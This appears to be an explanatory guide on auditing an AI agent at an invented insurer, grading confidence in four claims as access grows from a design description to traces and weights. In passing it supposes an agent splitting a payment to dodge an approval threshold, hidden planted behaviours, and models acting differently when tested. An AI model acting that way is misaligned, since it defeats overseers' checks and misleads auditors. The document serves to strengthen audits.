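- No payment above £10,000 goes out without a person's approval.
- The insurer instructs the agent not to reveal other customers' data.
- The agent reveals such data in under 1% of cases.
- The agent has no hidden behaviour that testing would miss.

The auditor starts with only an architecture description, then receives the prompts, then complete traces of 300 cases drawn at random from March, and finally the model's weights, which the auditor is free to run, inspect and retrain.

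In this example, "high" confidence means the auditor has direct evidence and nothing missing could plausibly reverse the conclusion. "Moderate" means the evidence bears directly on the claim, but the conclusion depends on a small sample or an assumption the auditor couldn't test. "Low" means missing evidence could easily reverse the conclusion. "No conclusion" doesn't mean the claim is false, because the evidence would look much the same whether or not the claim were true. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of a company's AI agents, makes the same point about its label "not established", which describes the limits of the audit.

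| Claim | Description only | Plus prompts | Plus 300 random traces | Plus weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large payment without approval | Moderate: ordinary software enforces this, if the insurer built the system as described | Moderate: the check doesn't depend on the prompts | Moderate: the traces match the description, but only four cases involved a large payment | Moderate: the check doesn't depend on the model |
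| Agent instructed to protect data | No conclusion: the description leaves out the prompts | Moderate: the instruction is in the copy that the insurer supplied | High: the instruction is in the recorded input of all 300 cases | High: the traces had already settled this |
| Data leaks in under 1% of cases | No conclusion: the same design could leak often or never | Low: models don't always follow instructions | Moderate: the sample had no leaks, but the upper bound is barely under 1% | Moderate: reading more cases would help more |
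| No hidden behaviour | No conclusion: the design doesn't determine what the model learned | No conclusion: the prompts don't either | No conclusion: a rare behaviour would probably not appear in 300 cases | Low: a search found nothing, but such searches often miss planted behaviours |

The auditor should report these grades separately instead of averaging them, since the approval check would work whatever the weights contained.

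Access to the weights raises the grade for only one of the four claims. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify the data and computing power needed for each question, as well as the access. The insurer's auditor would gain more from another 1,000 traces than from the weights, unless hidden behaviour was the main concern.

### Why random traces barely test the approval claim

The approval claim starts at moderate because the design would enforce approval. To raise the grade, the auditor needs to know that the check operated. A random sample provides little evidence of this because large payments make up only 1.5% of cases, so a sample of 300 would include four or five on average.

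Suppose the sample includes four large payments, all with approvals. The exact version of the rule of three, given in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), puts the upper bound on the share without approval at 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n clean cases, which is 53% for four. The sample alone therefore can't rule out that half of all large payments went out without approval.

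The auditor should instead check all 600 large payments. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)*, an international standard for accountants who carry out agreed checks without giving an opinion, includes a similar procedure in which the accountant lists every contract above $25,000 and compares each one with the bidding records. The insurer's auditor could use bank statements to list every transfer above £10,000 and compare each one with the approval log. If all 600 had approvals, the auditor could have high confidence in the claim for March without relying on a sample.

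ISCA warns that testing every item above a threshold provides no evidence about the items below it. If the agent split a £15,000 payment into two payments of £7,500, neither would be on the list. The auditor should therefore also look for several payments on the same case.

Even a complete match would show only that someone approved each payment. If staff see only a summary that the agent wrote, they could approve a bad payment because the summary left out the problem.

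### Why 300 clean traces are barely enough for the leak rate

For 300 cases with no leaks, the upper bound is 0.99%. The formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives 299 clean cases as the smallest sample that can support "under 1%" at this confidence level, only one fewer than the auditor has. If the insurer had withheld 40 of its 40,000 cases, and all 40 contained leaks, the bound would be about 1.1%.

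The calculation also requires the auditor to fix the sample size before reading any cases. An auditor who kept adding cases until the bound looked good would need a different method. The cases must be separate random draws. If the auditor picked 60 customers and read five cases for each, one unusual customer could affect five results, and the sample would be less informative than 300 separate draws.

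The auditor must also trust the readers and the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, discuss a similar invented case in which an agent checks suppliers' invoices. They warn that an AI auditor from the same model family as the agent is likely to miss what the agent misses. They cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. In our example, two people read the traces.

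Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that anyone who controls ordinary logs can rewrite them undetected. A company can make later changes detectable by signing each record and having an outsider keep a fingerprint of the log. The invented insurer doesn't do this, so the auditor must assume that nobody altered the traces.

### Why hidden behaviour stays hard to rule out

Suppose the agent has a hidden behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 cases. A random sample of 300 cases would still be clean 97% of the time, compared with 100% if the agent had no such behaviour. A clean sample is therefore only 1.03 times as probable without the behaviour as with it, so it is almost no help in deciding whether the agent has the behaviour.

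Forensic scientists make the same comparison between two explanations. On a scale in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which covers England and Wales, a ratio below about 3 means the findings don't help decide between them.

A search using the weights might also fall short of that standard. In the AuditBench experiments, the best tools found planted behaviours in at most 58% of runs. If the auditor's search does equally well, a clean result is about 2.4 times (1 / 0.42) as likely if the system has no hidden behaviour as if it has one. This ratio rates "low" on the grid, but a stricter auditor could write "no conclusion".

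More tests would help only if the behaviour isn't too rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate were one in 100, and at least 92,097 if it were one in 10,000.

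The agent might also behave differently in tests than in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score averaged across both can't reveal this. If half the situations are tests, a model that does something every time in tests and never in real use scores 50%, and so does a model that does it half the time in both.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs that the model recognises tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The auditor would still have to compare the model's behaviour in both situations.

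*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access from usable evidence and tests whether AI-written audit reports rely on internal evidence from a different case. The insurer's auditor should check that the weights come from the model version that handled the March cases.

The claim is also badly worded for an audit, because it covers only behaviours that testing would miss. A better claim would describe a search and its success rate: "We planted 20 behaviours in copies of the model, and our search found nine. The same search found none in the insurer's model."

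### The conclusion from a description alone

With only the architecture description, the auditor could write the following, using the US intelligence scale for likelihood:

> We can assess only one of the insurer's four claims. It is likely (55–80%) that no payment above £10,000 went out in March without a person's approval. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the design would block such a payment, but we could not check that the insurer built the system to this design. We read a description of the system dated 2 March. The insurer withheld the agent's prompts, citing security, and its case records, citing customers' privacy. The model's developer withheld the weights. We assumed that the description is accurate and complete and covers the system in use, which the insurer confirmed in writing but we did not test. If payments can take another route, the approval check may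 not apply to them. Our confidence would rise to high if bank statements and the approval log showed an approval for every payment above £10,000. A single such payment without an approval would show that the claim is false. We give no conclusion on whether the insurer instructs the agent to protect other customers' data, how often the agent reveals such data, or whether it has hidden behaviours, because the description is consistent with any answer to these questions.

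The bank statements and approval log might be easier to obtain than the case records, because they contain less about customers' private lives.

### The conclusion with 300 random traces

ODNI's rules require a clear main message at the start of a report with several judgments. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend printing the original claim beside the narrower one that the evidence supports. With the description, prompts and traces, the auditor could do both:

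> We found evidence for three of the insurer's four claims. We give no conclusion on the fourth, that the agent has no hidden behaviour that testing would miss. It is very likely (80–95%) that the agent revealed other customers' data in under 1% of cases in March, as the insurer claims. Our confidence in this is moderate. We found no leaks in 300 randomly drawn cases, but this gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99%, barely under the claimed limit. It is also very likely (80–95%) that no payment above £10,000 went out in March without a person's approval. Our confidence is again moderate, because the traces match the design but only four of the 300 cases involved such a payment. It is almost certain (95–99%) that the insurer instructed the agent throughout March not to reveal other customers' data. Our confidence in this is high, because the instruction is in the recorded input of all 300 cases.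 We read the description, the prompts and the 300 traces, but the model's developer withheld the weights. We assumed that nobody had altered the traces and that our two readers recognised most leaks. We checked the insurer's list of 40,000 cases against the developer's bills and found none missing. A new random sample of 1,000 cases with no leaks would lower the bound to 0.3% and raise our confidence in the leak rate to high. Finding an approval for each of the 600 large payments would raise our confidence in the approval claim to high. Our conclusions lapse if the insurer changes the model, prompts or tools.

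The approval claim has gone from "likely" to "very likely", but the confidence grade is still moderate. Before reading the traces, the auditor mainly doubted whether the insurer had built the system as described. The traces mostly remove that doubt, but they wouldn't include a payment that bypassed the agent.

The auditor has to judge the likelihood of the leak-rate claim separately, because the 95% in the upper bound isn't the chance that the claim is true. That judgment depends on which leak rates seemed plausible before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible, the chance that the true rate is below 1% would be about 95% after 300 clean cases. If the readers would notice only four in five leaks, the chance would fall to about 91%. "Very likely (80–95%)" is therefore a fair description.

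### If the insurer chooses the traces

If the insurer picks the 300 traces instead, the auditor has no valid upper bound on the leak rate. That grade falls from moderate to low, the same as if the auditor had seen no traces. The grade for the instruction falls from high to moderate, because the insurer could have picked cases from days when the prompt included it. The approval claim stays at moderate because it depends mainly on the design.

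A leak found in the material the insurer selected would still prove that the agent can leak data. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar distinction for tests. If it is doubtful that tests resemble real use, a claim that a model can do something still holds, but a claim about how often it does so becomes weaker.

The auditor should ask how the insurer selected the cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to come with a statement of whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. If the insurer supplied every case from 10 March, the auditor can draw a conclusion about that day. Otherwise the conclusion covers only the cases supplied: "We found no leaks in the 300 cases the insurer chose. We do not know how it chose them, so we cannot estimate how often the agent leaks data."

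Under the IAASB standard, choosing procedures in order to bias readers is a sign that an engagement is unsuitable. If the insurer insisted on choosing the traces and planned to advertise the result, the auditor might do better to decline the work.

### If the auditor can't publish the prompts

Now suppose the auditor reads the prompts, but the insurer forbids publishing them. The auditor's grades stay the same because the evidence is the same. Writing "The insurer withheld the prompts" would mislead readers into thinking that the auditor hadn't seen them. The auditor could write: "We read the prompts in force throughout March. They tell the agent not to reveal other customers' data. The insurer did not permit us to publish the wording."

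That summary would be unfair if the prompts contained an important exception, such as allowing the agent to discuss a case with anyone who knows the policy number. The auditor should then at least add, "The instruction has an exception that we consider important and may not describe." If the insurer forbids even this sentence, the auditor should give no public conclusion on the instruction. When an accountant can't describe a finding without revealing confidential information, the IAASB standard suggests consulting colleagues, a professional body or a lawyer. The auditor could also publish a fingerprint of the prompts, so that a regulator who later obtained them could confirm they were the same ones.

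### Wordings to avoid

| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "We verified that large payments need approval." | "We read a description in which the payment system rejects transfers above £10,000 without an approval code. We did not test the system." |
| "We found no evidence of data leaks." | "We read 300 of the 40,000 cases from March, drawn at random, and found no leaks." |
| "The leak rate was 0%." | "We found leaks in 0 of 300 random cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99%." |
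| "The traces are consistent with the agent having no hidden behaviour." | "The traces would probably look the same if the agent had a rare hidden behaviour, so we give no conclusion." |
| "We will re-evaluate the hidden-behaviour claim if we receive the weights." | "We have not been able to evaluate the hidden-behaviour claim. With the weights, we could search for some hidden behaviours." |

The IAASB standard warns that "we verify" and "we certify" can sound like an auditor's opinion. It suggests more specific verbs, such as "compare", "inspect" and "recalculate". Words such as "test" and "examine" are too vague unless the auditor explains what the work involved.

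The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes "I found none of the material", which describes the result of a search, from "None of the material was present", which might be false. "We found no evidence" also describes the result of a search, but it leaves out how hard the auditor looked. A reported 0% has a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that the figure might be rounded, and that even a count means little unless readers know how the evaluator chose the cases and defined failure.

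"Consistent with" is misleading because the same evidence may fit the opposite conclusion equally well. *Science and 'Consistent with' Evidence* describes its use in the trials of Guy Paul Morin, a Canadian wrongly convicted of murder. Witnesses had used "match" and "consistent with" to describe hair and fibre evidence, and a public inquiry found that both terms were potentially misleading and had contributed to misunderstanding of the findings. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to avoid "consistent with" when a suspect has given no account of events, because the findings may also fit an explanation that nobody has put forward. An AI auditor who has heard only the company's account is in a similar position, and should ask what the evidence would look like if the company were wrong.
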